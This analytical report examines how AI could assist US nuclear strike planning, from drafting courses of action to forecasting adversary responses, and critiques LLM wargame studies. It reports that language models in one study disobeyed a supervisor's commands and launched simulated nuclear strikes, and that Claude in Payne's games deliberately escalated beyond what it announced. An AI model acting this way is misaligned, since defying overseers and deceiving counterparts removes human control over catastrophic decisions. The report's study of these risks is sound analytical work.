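Once planners have assigned weapons to targets, staff still have to write the plan, make its parts fit together, compare it with the alternatives and brief it to a commander. Analysts have proposed using AI for all of this work, but officials have confirmed far fewer uses. In 2026 two American commanders said their staffs were using AI to plan routes and manage assets, and the examples they gave came from transport and supply.

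### Drafting a course of action

A course of action is one of several alternative plans that a staff puts before a commander. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, published a detailed design in April for software that would produce one. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry, and the design is for conventional operations, with examples from ground combat. It follows four steps that army staffs already use:

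1. In mission analysis, a language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the unit's tasks, purpose and constraints. It also suggests tasks that the order implies but does not state, such as securing a road in order to reach a hill.
2. In development, other programs combine the results with maps, weather and reports of enemy positions, then generate several ways to do the job with the forces available.
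3. In analysis, a wargaming program plays each plan against the enemy's most likely plan.
4. In selection, the system compares the plans' chances of success, expected losses and reliability. It recommends one and shows its reasons, and the commander decides.

Park and colleagues match the software to the task instead of using one large model for everything. Simple rules are enough to define the area of operations, while image-recognition programs process pictures. A generative model estimates the positions of unseen enemy units from their doctrine and the terrain. The map shows units that sensors have observed in solid lines and the model's estimates in dashed lines. Nuclear planners would need the same distinction, because a strike aimed at an estimated position could easily miss.

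Park and colleagues propose the design but leave testing to future work. They claim that current AI can generate every possible course of action once it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. But they admit that their example, in which a battalion attacks a hill and a road held by about three companies, is far simpler than a real operation.

They also leave out strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics, but any nuclear option involves both. A President might reject a militarily effective strike because it would alarm an ally or close off negotiations. Mission analysis would probably carry over best to nuclear planning, since the guidance STRATCOM receives is also written text.

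Park and colleagues say mission analysis demands more precision than any other planning step, because a misread order leads to flawed plans later. Students at the US Marine Corps' staff college were more likely to use a language model in this step than in later ones, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. That is fairly safe if they only want more ideas, since the group can discard the bad ones. A constraint the model leaves out is more dangerous, because the group might not go back to the order to look for it.

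### Checking routes and timing

Small changes to a strike plan can cause problems elsewhere. In a hypothetical option, the draft schedules two bombers to refuel from the same tanker at 02:00, but the tanker needs 20 minutes for each. A planner could delay the second bomber by 20 minutes. Its weapon would then arrive at 04:20 instead of 04:00, just as a submarine-launched missile explodes over a nearby radar, and the explosion could destroy the bomber's weapon.

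The planner could delay the missile by ten minutes, but then the radar would still be working when the first bomber has to fly past it at 04:25. Refueling the second bomber first solves the problem. That bomber's weapon still arrives at 04:00, the missile destroys the radar at 04:20, and the first bomber passes safely at 04:45.

A person can solve this scheduling problem for three weapons, but with 200 there are 19,900 pairs of arrival times to compare, before anyone considers tankers or radars. Conventional software suits this work, and the planners of SIOP-63 already used computers for it. Machine learning could improve the estimates that go into the schedule, such as flight times in the expected winds.

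Linking several tools also creates a risk that an error in one will carry over into another. McDonnell and colleagues imagine an AI program that tracks enemy air defences and passes its results to a second program that plans bomber routes. If the first program malfunctions, the second could send a bomber straight through the defences. A planner who checked the route's distance, fuel and timing would find nothing wrong with it.

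### What Correll and Reed said in 2026

In early June 2026 Correll gave a joint interview with General Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which moves troops and equipment for the other commands. Both said their staffs were increasingly using AI and machine learning to plan routing and asset management faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026).

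Reed said AI helps his staff predict from the weather and sea conditions where they can speed up a movement, where it will slow down and where they may have to change the route. He also said it helps TRANSCOM give Correll options sooner, so that Correll can "accelerate the development of options for his scheme of maneuver", meaning his plan for moving forces in an operation.

This is the interview's closest link between AI and strike planning, but it is indirect. TRANSCOM offers options for moving and supporting forces, and STRATCOM's staff build their own plan around those options. Correll named global strike as the obvious part of his mission that TRANSCOM supports, but he did not say that AI was choosing routes for nuclear bombers or drafting nuclear options. He said STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about the technology it uses in its nuclear forces and would keep a human in the loop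 for decisions.

During the conventional campaign against Iran, TRANSCOM often rerouted aircraft and other assets through alternative ports and airfields, DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April. Reed said the command never plans around "a single point of success". Routing software can be useful in such a campaign even if some of its suggestions are poor, because staff can correct them before the next flight, but a nuclear strike might leave no opportunity to correct a mistake.

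### Comparing options and preparing the briefing

Drafting options faster doesn't give staff more time to check them. If each option takes 20 minutes to check and the staff have an hour, they can check only three, however many the software drafts. Denzel (2026) makes a related point about military headquarters in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*. He accepts that AI is good at absorbing guidance, reorganising material and writing clear strategic prose, but thinks headquarters now most lack "the willingness to say no".

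Software can help planners screen strike options by listing each one's damage expectancy, estimated casualties, preparation time and the forces that would remain. It can safely drop an option that is worse than another on every measure, as long as those measures cover everything that matters. Choosing between a faster option and one that would kill fewer civilians requires judgement.

According to Saltini and colleagues, command centres already have software that quickly presents options and their consequences to leaders. A language model could also write a briefing comparing the options, but its choice of words could mislead. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a leader who asks an AI whether the evidence suggests that an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". The AI might say yes because it treats any probability above 50 per cent as likely, while the leader takes the word to mean much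 closer to certain. A briefing that gave the estimated probability and the evidence behind it would reduce this risk.

### Revising an option in a crisis

Saltini and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), expect AI to be used in NC3 mainly for strategic warning and decision support. They consider adaptive targeting a secondary but vital use, and describe a program that takes in new intelligence, re-ranks targets and suggests different weapons for them. Parts of their account are inference.

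In the hypothetical crisis below, a plan assigns a land-based missile to the garrison of a mobile missile unit and a submarine-launched missile, which has a shorter flight, to a command post. At 09:00 a satellite photographs the unit's launchers in a valley 60 kilometres from the garrison.

| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The target moves | An analyst confirms that the launchers are in the valley | Existing practice; Cotton wanted AI to help process such images |
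| The record changes | Software enters the new location and marks the old option as out of date | Staff already update target records; continuous automatic updating is IST's inference |
| The priority changes | The tool moves the unit from 12th to 3rd on the target list because it has left its base | IST's inference |
| The delivery platform changes | The tool proposes using the submarine-launched missile, because the launchers may move again soon | Revising options in a crisis is existing practice; doing it in minutes is an official aim; having AI propose the platform is IST's inference |
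| A planner checks the proposal | The planner sees that no weapon now covers the command post, and assigns the land-based missile to it | Human involvement is official policy; this form of review is IST's inference |
| A commander approves it | The revised option is ready for the President to consider | Approval at this step is IST's inference; under existing practice, only the President can order the strike |

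The planner's correction works because the command post cannot move, so the longer flight matters little. The tool did not find this option because it searched only for the best weapon for one target. A better program would have reassigned both missiles together, but only if it had been instructed to keep the command post covered.

Suppose the tool takes 3 minutes, the planner 20, the commander 10 and the missile's flight 15. The weapon could arrive 48 minutes after the satellite's photograph, not counting the time the President needs to decide. If staff took an hour to draft the change by hand, the weapon would arrive after 105 minutes. The tool makes the difference only if the launchers stay in the valley for between 48 and 105 minutes. At 40 kilometres an hour, launchers that left right after the photograph could be 32 kilometres away by the time the faster strike arrived. With or without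 the tool, the staff would need a fresh sighting just before launch.

Experts disagree about how close this is to reality. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into NC3. They cite, among other evidence, agreements between the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the government laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons. But those agreements cover research and the testing of the models' risks, so they are weak evidence about strike planning at STRATCOM.

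Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's March 2025 statement to the Senate, in which he discussed bringing AI into the "nuclear systems architecture". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, cites the same statement as a sign of growing momentum towards using AI in NC3. Cotton's statement shows an intention to adopt AI, but not that STRATCOM has a tool like the one in the example.

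### Would leaders have more time to think?

McDonnell and colleagues, at the research organisation CNA, explain how AI could give leaders more time. If Russia or China launched intercontinental missiles at the United States, its leaders would have about 30 minutes to choose and carry out a response before the warheads began to explode. Forces would need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order once they received it, which leaves 15 to 25 minutes for the earlier steps.

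If staff spend ten of those minutes assessing the attack and preparing options, leaders have 5 to 15 minutes to decide. If AI halved the staff's time, leaders would have 10 to 20. McDonnell and colleagues add that AI could provide earlier warning and send orders faster. It could also help small staffs working from aircraft after an attack on their headquarters. If AI made the forces themselves more likely to survive, leaders would have less reason to fire before losing them.

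Slow staff work has left leaders with less time in the past. At the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, at least 36 hours passed between when an American spy plane photographed Soviet forces in Cuba and when analysts alerted senior officials.

Shanahan reaches the opposite conclusion about speed. He accepts that AI could improve warning, but thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions, or of reducing people's role in them, probably outweigh the benefits. Under time pressure, people are more likely to trust a machine's output and miss its errors. He warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. He gives no measurements to support his judgement.

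McDonnell and colleagues also write that if one country uses AI to act faster, its rivals will want to catch up, and leaders on all sides could end up with less time. They point to the change from bombers to intercontinental missiles, which cut American leaders' response time from several hours to about 20 minutes. The comparison is imperfect, because that time was lost to faster weapons rather than faster staff work. AI would shorten a rival's response time in the same way if it let a country find and attack the rival's forces sooner.

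The two sides are partly describing different crises. When missiles are already in the air, their flight time sets the deadline, so leaders can use any minutes their staff save. A crisis that lasts for days has no such deadline, and if the staff can produce an option in two minutes, advisers may press for a decision in ten. A rival that expects this may disperse its launchers earlier or fire sooner.

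Official statements do not make clear why commanders want faster planning. Cotton hoped to bring a President options in minutes, which could leave more time for deliberation. Correll told DefenseScoop that AI was helping his staff "accelerate decision loops" faster than America's adversaries could, which sounds more like an attempt to outpace them.

Exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. Officials could run the same crisis with and without the tool and record when the options arrived, when the leaders decided and how many planted errors they caught. If the tool delivered options eight minutes earlier, leaders would have eight more minutes to consider them, unless they also decided eight minutes earlier. The effect on a rival is much harder to test. It probably depends most on whether the rival believes its forces could survive an attack, since a government confident of this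 does not need to rush. McDonnell and colleagues could not say whether AI in nuclear operations would raise or lower the overall risk.

### Combining conventional and nuclear plans

American strategy already calls for planners to include non-nuclear capabilities, partly because a President with a good conventional option may not need a nuclear one. McDonnell and colleagues describe one way AI could make such an option possible. To destroy mobile launchers, a country might have to fire many nuclear warheads across the area where they patrol. If AI improved surveillance and guidance, the country might be able to destroy them with conventional missiles instead.

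The country that owns the launchers might find a conventional strike just as threatening as a nuclear one, because it would still lose its nuclear forces. Its leaders could decide to use those forces while they had the chance. A conventional option may therefore avoid American nuclear use but still provoke nuclear use by the other side.

Conventional and nuclear forces also share aircraft, command centres and communications, an overlap that analysts call entanglement. Saltini and colleagues say this can make it hard for an adversary to tell whether a move is conventional or nuclear. The Pentagon intends to connect some of these systems more closely. Integrating NC3 is one of five lines of effort in its strategy for linking the sensors and forces of all the services, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Hays accepts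 that NC3 has to fit with this wider programme but warns the Pentagon not to let nuclear safety and control become a lower priority.

A planning tool could cause a false alarm even if its calculations are correct. Suppose a staff uses it to plan a conventional strike with as few tankers as possible, and the resulting plan moves B-52s and their tankers to a northern base. The adversary would see nuclear-capable bombers with the tankers they need to reach its territory, and could not see that the plan is conventional. An experienced planner might avoid that base for this reason, but the tool would do so only if someone had included this risk in its constraints.

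An adversary might jam a satellite to disrupt conventional strikes, unaware that the satellite also carries nuclear messages. American leaders could misread the jamming as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces.

AI output can also reach nuclear plans indirectly, through shared software. Park and colleagues cite a March 2026 Washington Post report that Anthropic's language model Claude, used within the Maven Smart System, helped US forces analyse intelligence and prioritise possible targets. If planners built a combined option from targets prioritised this way, a language model would have influenced a nuclear plan without running on a nuclear network. Shanahan wants officials to require disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear courses of action.

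Complete separation would prevent each staff from seeing when the other's movements might cause alarm. A tool with access to both plans could warn both staffs. McDonnell and colleagues suggest using AI to identify routine missile tests, exercises and reconnaissance flights that might cross an adversary's red lines during a crisis. This would work only if the tool's estimate of those red lines was reasonably accurate.

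### Errors in drafts by language models

A language model's draft might falsely state that an allied government has agreed to let bombers cross its territory. A planner can catch this by checking the claim against the original record, but checking every claim uses up some of the time the model saved.

Missing constraints are harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to check. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a planner who asks an AI to maximise the chance of destroying a target, without giving it any other limits. The resulting strike destroys the target but throws up dust and fallout that ruin other strikes nearby. Here the planner left out the constraint, but a language model could also drop one that was in the guidance. If the guidance contains 20 constraints and the model has a 98 per cent chance of including each one, independently of the others, it will include all 20 in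 only about two drafts out of three. Staff could reduce this risk by keeping a separate list of the constraints and checking each draft against it.

Several options can also depend on the same assumption. Suppose a model drafts three options that use different aircraft and routes, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being feasible. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one option is feasible is 99 per cent. But if all three need tankers from the same base, and the only doubt is whether that base will be open, the chance is still 80 per cent. The commander would seem to have three choices but could lose them all at once. A planner can check for this by asking what single failure would stop each option.

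Published tests offer only indirect evidence of how often such errors would occur in nuclear planning. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who placed 12 language models in simulated crises. Some models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. The models were choosing actions rather than drafting options for an officer to review, and developers have since released much more capable models. The result is still a reason not to rely on a written instruction as the only safeguard.

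Army trials are closer to the task of building and revising strike options. The Army Research Laboratory has built an experimental planning tool called COA-GPT, which it hopes will cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. In 2024 the government invited proposals for automating course-of-action development for battalions. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* describes an attempt to do this with Palantir's software and a model trained further on military manuals. A model trained this way may learn the format of a good plan without learning which plans would work, so testers need to judge its plans by their results as well as their format.

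Research also needs to cover the officers who use AI. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the Army has experimented with generative AI in planning for several years, but that its true effect on human thinking and decision-making is unexplored. McDonnell and colleagues worry that staff who rely on AI for analysis could gradually lose the skill to do it themselves. Officers who no longer drafted options would be less likely to notice that a good one was missing.

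## Forecasting how an adversary would respond

A strike option that achieves its military aim can still be disastrous if the adversary answers with a nuclear attack. Staffs already try to judge the likely response, and some analysts want AI to estimate how probable each response is. These estimates would be much harder to check than a route or a weapon assignment, because there are very few comparable past cases.

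### The Heritage Foundation proposal

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (August 2026), Robert Peters proposes a model that would estimate how China would respond to each American strike option. Peters is acting director of a national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. The model would combine an account of Chinese decision-making, profiles of individual leaders, China's assumed aims, the current forces of every country in the war and an estimate of how much each side thinks it has at stake.

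His main example is an American attack that destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. He made up these results to show what the model might produce:

- 68 per cent: large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan
- 20 per cent: no response
- 10 per cent: a nuclear strike that destroys the American base on Guam
- 2 per cent: a nuclear strike on Hawaii

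Peters also imagines a case in which China has already used a nuclear weapon and the President has ordered a nuclear reply that won't escalate the war further. A commander would use the model to estimate which of several options was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear response.

He wants commanders to treat the results as a "single input" and says people should never give AI the authority to choose targets or courses of action. He argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an adversary's response better than people can, so his case depends on whether it can. The nearest official statement came from Correll, who expressed interest in wargaming systems that quickly model missions, though this modeling may not have included predicting an enemy's decisions.

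The four percentages add up to 100, so they assign no probability to a blockade of Taiwan, an attack on American satellites or a nuclear test explosion as a warning. They also cover only one strike, for which the combined chance of a nuclear response is 12 per cent. If the United States carried out three such strikes, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one nuclear response would be about 32 per cent. Peters wants planners to know how far they can take a war without provoking nuclear use, so they would need the risk of the whole campaign as well as of each strike.

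### Ways to build a forecasting tool

A game-theoretic model lists each side's choices and what each outcome is worth to it, then works out what a leader who wanted the best result would do. Suppose a leader believes that a nuclear strike on Guam would gain 30 units if the United States backed down and lose 100 if it retaliated, while holding back is worth zero. If he thinks the chance of retaliation is 20 per cent, the strike has an expected value of +4 and the model predicts that he will order it. At 25 per cent, the value is −2.5 and the model predicts that he will hold back. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to know a leader's private estimate precisely enough to distinguish between these two cases.

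Analysts can also write a program for each person or organisation involved, such as a leader, a missile commander or an allied government. Rules set what information each program has and how it responds, and the analysts run the simulation thousands of times under different assumptions. The force-sizing simulations work in a similar way, but their main uncertainty is whether a weapon survives rather than what a person will decide.

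A language model can play the role of a leader when given a profile of that leader and a description of the crisis. It can use speeches, biographies and military writings that would be hard to turn into a formula.

Statistical forecasting looks for patterns in past cases. Political scientists have recorded international crises and military disputes in datasets such as International Crisis Behavior and Militarized Interstate Dispute. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) drew on both to write test scenarios for language models. The datasets could help estimate how often a state answers a conventional attack with one of its own, but they contain almost nothing on nuclear responses.

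The same percentage would mean something different with each method:

| Method | What it needs | What a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Each side's choices, values and beliefs | Striking is the leader's best choice under 10 per cent of the assumptions tried |
| Simulated agents | Rules for how each person or organisation behaves | 10 per cent of the simulated wars include a strike |
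| Language model | A leader profile, a description of the crisis and relevant texts | The model chooses a strike in 10 per cent of repeated runs, or gives 10 per cent when asked for an estimate |
| Statistical forecast | Many similar cases with known outcomes | Leaders ordered a strike in 10 per cent of similar cases |

Only the last meaning is a frequency observed in the real world. A commander who saw "10 per cent" on a screen would need to know which method produced it.

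### Checking the percentages

Testers would have to check the tool's percentages against known cases, as they do with the confidence levels on target records. They can't do this for nuclear responses because there is no set of comparable nuclear crises. The only nuclear attacks in war were those on Japan in 1945, and Japan had no nuclear weapons.

The long record without nuclear use since then doesn't prove that the risk in any one crisis is tiny. Even 100 comparable crises without nuclear use wouldn't rule out a 3 per cent risk in each, because a risk of that size would produce such a record about 5 per cent of the time.

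Small probabilities are also hard to tell apart. Suppose a tool gives a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike in each of 100 similar crises, but the true rate is 5 per cent. On average, five of the crises would lead to a strike, but about 12 per cent of the time two or fewer would, and the tool would appear accurate. Testers would need roughly 400 cases to cut the chance of mistaking either rate for the other to about 5 per cent. The difference matters because a President might accept a risk of one in 50 but reject one in 20.

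Testers could instead check the tool's forecasts of more common events, such as responses to sanctions, military exercises or conventional attacks. Accurate forecasts would be some evidence that the tool can predict how a government usually behaves. They could support a figure like Peters's 68 per cent, but they would be much weaker evidence for his 2 per cent, because a leader considering a nuclear strike would be in a situation that no Chinese leader has faced.

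Famous crises are a poor test of a language model's forecasting ability. Its training text probably includes many accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the model could recall the outcome without predicting anything. For a fair test, staff would have to record the model's forecasts before the events happened and compare them with human analysts' forecasts.

Errors in the tool's risk estimates could mislead commanders even if, as a defender of the proposal could argue, they need only a ranking of the options by risk. The ranking would still be correct if the tool doubled every risk, but the tool's errors might be larger for some options than for others, for example if it misjudged how Chinese leaders would see an attack near their nuclear forces. And if ten options all carried a true risk of 5 per cent, the one that looked safest would be the one whose risk the tool had underestimated most.

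### Earlier wargames with language models

Officials have long used wargames to study nuclear war, which they can't observe. In 1983 the US wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The result shocked the participants and helped move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025).

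By 2024 researchers were using language models to play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario, which had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

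Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University also began experimenting that year with five commercially available models as strategic decision-makers (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Schneider said the AI was "always playing Curtis LeMay", a Cold War general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, her team suspected that the models had learned this aggression from their training text, because writing about international crises tends to focus on conflict and escalation.

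These experiments tested language models that are now old, so the results are weaker evidence of how current models would behave.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a larger test in the paper *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

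Payne loosely based the countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. The games used seven scenarios, including a race for minerals, a test of an alliance and fear of a surprise attack. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

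On each turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. They assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and their own ability to forecast.
2. They predicted the opponent's next action and said how confident they were.
3. They announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.

The program then revealed both actions at once. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw a description of each action but not the number the program used to rank it. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would raise the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintentional.

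The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. The wins in the table exclude games between copies of the same model, but the last column includes them.

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with deadlines | Reached "limited nuclear use" or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
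| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 responded most to deadlines. It reached "limited nuclear use" or higher in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks.

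The rules explain some of this aggression. Escalation won territory, and the victory conditions did not include civilian deaths. Threatening to destroy cities gained less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. According to the instructions for the surprise-attack scenario, success required "decisive nuclear action" and failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A model that followed these instructions would use nuclear weapons even if it was more cautious elsewhere.

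Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Nobody tested how human players would behave under the same rules. He expected newer models to replace these three soon, and developers have since released more capable ones.

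### What the 95 per cent figure counts

News reports and advocates widely quote the 95 per cent figure from Payne's paper, but he uses it for two different results. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides made nuclear signals, which could be as little as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. At least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher level in 20 games as well.

Payne describes the second result as tactical nuclear use, meaning use on or near a battlefield. But two of the higher levels are threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a "final nuclear warning" while preparing to attack. A side could reach either level without setting off a weapon. The count therefore shows only that at most 20 games included a nuclear explosion.

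King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used both versions, referring to signalling in the headline and to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one detonation in 20 of 21 games. Peters likewise writes that AI "employed nuclear weapons" in 95 per cent of the simulated conflicts.

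Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported tactical nuclear use in about 75 per cent of games. That is close to 76 per cent, the average of the three rates in the table, but this average is the share of players who reached that level, not the share of games in which at least one player did. Live Science also noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

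### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A test published in August 2026 produced much less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios covering nuclear escalation, arms control, proliferation (whether to build nuclear weapons) and non-proliferation (how strongly to oppose another country's programme). They turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country making the decision and, in the escalation scenarios, adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models and collected 380,560 responses.

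In each of the 76 escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers shuffled the order of the actions each time. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, and the share of responses recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model.

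The answers often changed when Jensen and colleagues repeated a prompt. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear action in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asked only once could misjudge what the model usually recommends.

Changing the country affected the models' recommendations more than adding pressure did. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of recommendations for North Korea were nuclear, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Telling the models that the country's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share significantly for three of them, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

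The large difference from Payne's results comes partly from what each team counted. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, with two players choosing on each turn, so an average game had about 31 chances for a nuclear strike. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of leading to a strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest could come from the models, the scenarios or rules that rewarded escalation.

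Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, and there was no correct answer to score the models against. The fixed choices also left out actions such as asking for more information or consulting allies. When the researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Most of the models' suggestions combined the listed actions or attached conditions to them. This supports letting a forecasting tool suggest responses its designers did not list.

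### Playing a leader and predicting one

Payne's games and the benchmark mainly show what a model does when it plays or advises a leader, but Peters needs a model that can predict what real Chinese leaders would do. A cautious analyst can correctly predict that a reckless leader will attack, and a model that recommends restraint might do the same. An aggressive model could also forecast accurately if the staff asked it for a prediction instead of a recommendation.

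How a model acts still matters if staff use it to draft options or advise on them, because an aggressive model could affect their decisions even if they never asked it for a forecast. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody was giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that strategists already used such models for advice.

In Payne's paper, each model forecast its opponent's next action. On a scale from −95 (surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Depending on the model, 51 to 66 per cent of forecasts were within 50 points, which Payne counted as exact.

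That standard is loose for conventional war. Artillery exchanges and limited air strikes score 60, while all-out conventional war with general mobilisation scores 100. A model that forecast limited air strikes when its opponent chose all-out conventional war would have made an "exact" forecast, even though it would have badly misled a general about the scale of the war.

The worst forecasting errors came near deadlines. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 repeatedly made threats that went further than its actions. Late in the game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what it would do when about to lose, and the same could be true of a government that had been restrained in every previous crisis.

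All these forecasts were about other language models, so they can't show whether a model would predict a Chinese leader more accurately than an experienced analyst. According to Payne's summary, the models in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. That result is more discouraging for Peters, because his leader profiles would be of little use if his model treated a cautious leader and a reckless one almost alike.

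### Finding responses that planners have missed

The strongest argument for these tools is that they could suggest responses planners hadn't considered, even if their percentages were inaccurate. A staff planning the attack on Hainan might concentrate on the risk that China would retaliate with missile strikes against Guam. A language model could suggest that China might cut undersea cables, seize a small island or threaten a country that hosts American bases. China specialists could then judge whether each idea was plausible. They would lose only a few minutes on a bad suggestion and might discover a danger that the staff had missed.

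Staff could also use a model to challenge their assumptions. They could write down the response they expect, then ask the model for the strongest evidence that they are wrong. They could also have it forecast the response to the same crisis under several accounts of what the Chinese leadership wants. If the forecast changed under one of them, intelligence analysts would know to investigate whether that account is accurate. An exercise could test whether this helps by giving the same plan to staffs with and without the tool and having independent specialists count the plausible responses that each staff found.

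On ChinaTalk, Vaddi described scenario planning at the White House as very human-intensive. He thought AI might provide a reasonable starting point, but people would still have to take part because people make the decisions in both countries. Intelligence analysts preparing for dozens of possible crises would welcome a faster first draft.

Payne also sees value in running thousands of simulated crises, provided researchers first establish where the models' reasoning matches people's and where it differs. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, is more favourable to such simulations. It reports that in both AI simulations and tabletop exercises, nuclear use appeared most plausible when the stakes were critical but did not threaten a state's existence. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because the models and the people in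 the exercises may have learned from the same books on strategy.

Decisive victories were rare in the simulations that the RUSI article describes, while every one of Payne's games had a winner and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. Payne's rules made a winner likely, so planners should be wary of treating the end of a simulated war as a forecast.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) responded to alarming headlines about AI wargames. According to a summary by the blogger stzifkas (*The Models Learned Escalation From Us*, 2026), Panda and Reddie argue that how a model behaves in a simulated crisis is a separate question from what makes a wargame valuable. Much of a wargame's value comes from watching how people think under pressure and with little information. Officials who read an AI's report of the Proud Prophet wargame might have learned how the war ended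 without being shocked into changing their minds.

### How a forecast could mislead

US doctrine warns planners against mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as they do, and a model can make a similar mistake. In Payne's games, Claude often escalated further than it had announced. GPT-5.2, which prioritized consistency, concluded that Claude was bad at judging its own actions, but Claude's mismatch between words and actions was deliberate. A planner who read only GPT-5.2's assessment might have tried to reassure an opponent that was exploiting restraint.

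Giving a model more information about China would not necessarily solve this. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of responses in detail, and a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The policy is public, so any analyst would know about it. Planners most want to know whether Chinese leaders would keep to it after losing an important base, and those leaders may keep their intentions secret or not have decided.

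Leaders also have reasons to mislead. A government that wants to prevent an attack may exaggerate how readily it would use nuclear weapons. A tool that treated every threat as sincere would overstate the danger, but one that treated threats as bluffs might miss a real one, as Gemini did. If China knew that the Pentagon relied on such a tool, it could write its speeches and military publications partly to influence the forecast.

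The wording of the question can affect the answer too. A study by Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A staff modelling Chinese leaders would have to choose between English and Chinese, and the choice might change the estimated risk of the same strike. Reporting the range of answers across languages, wordings and repeated runs would be more honest than giving a single percentage, though the range could be too wide for a commander to act on.

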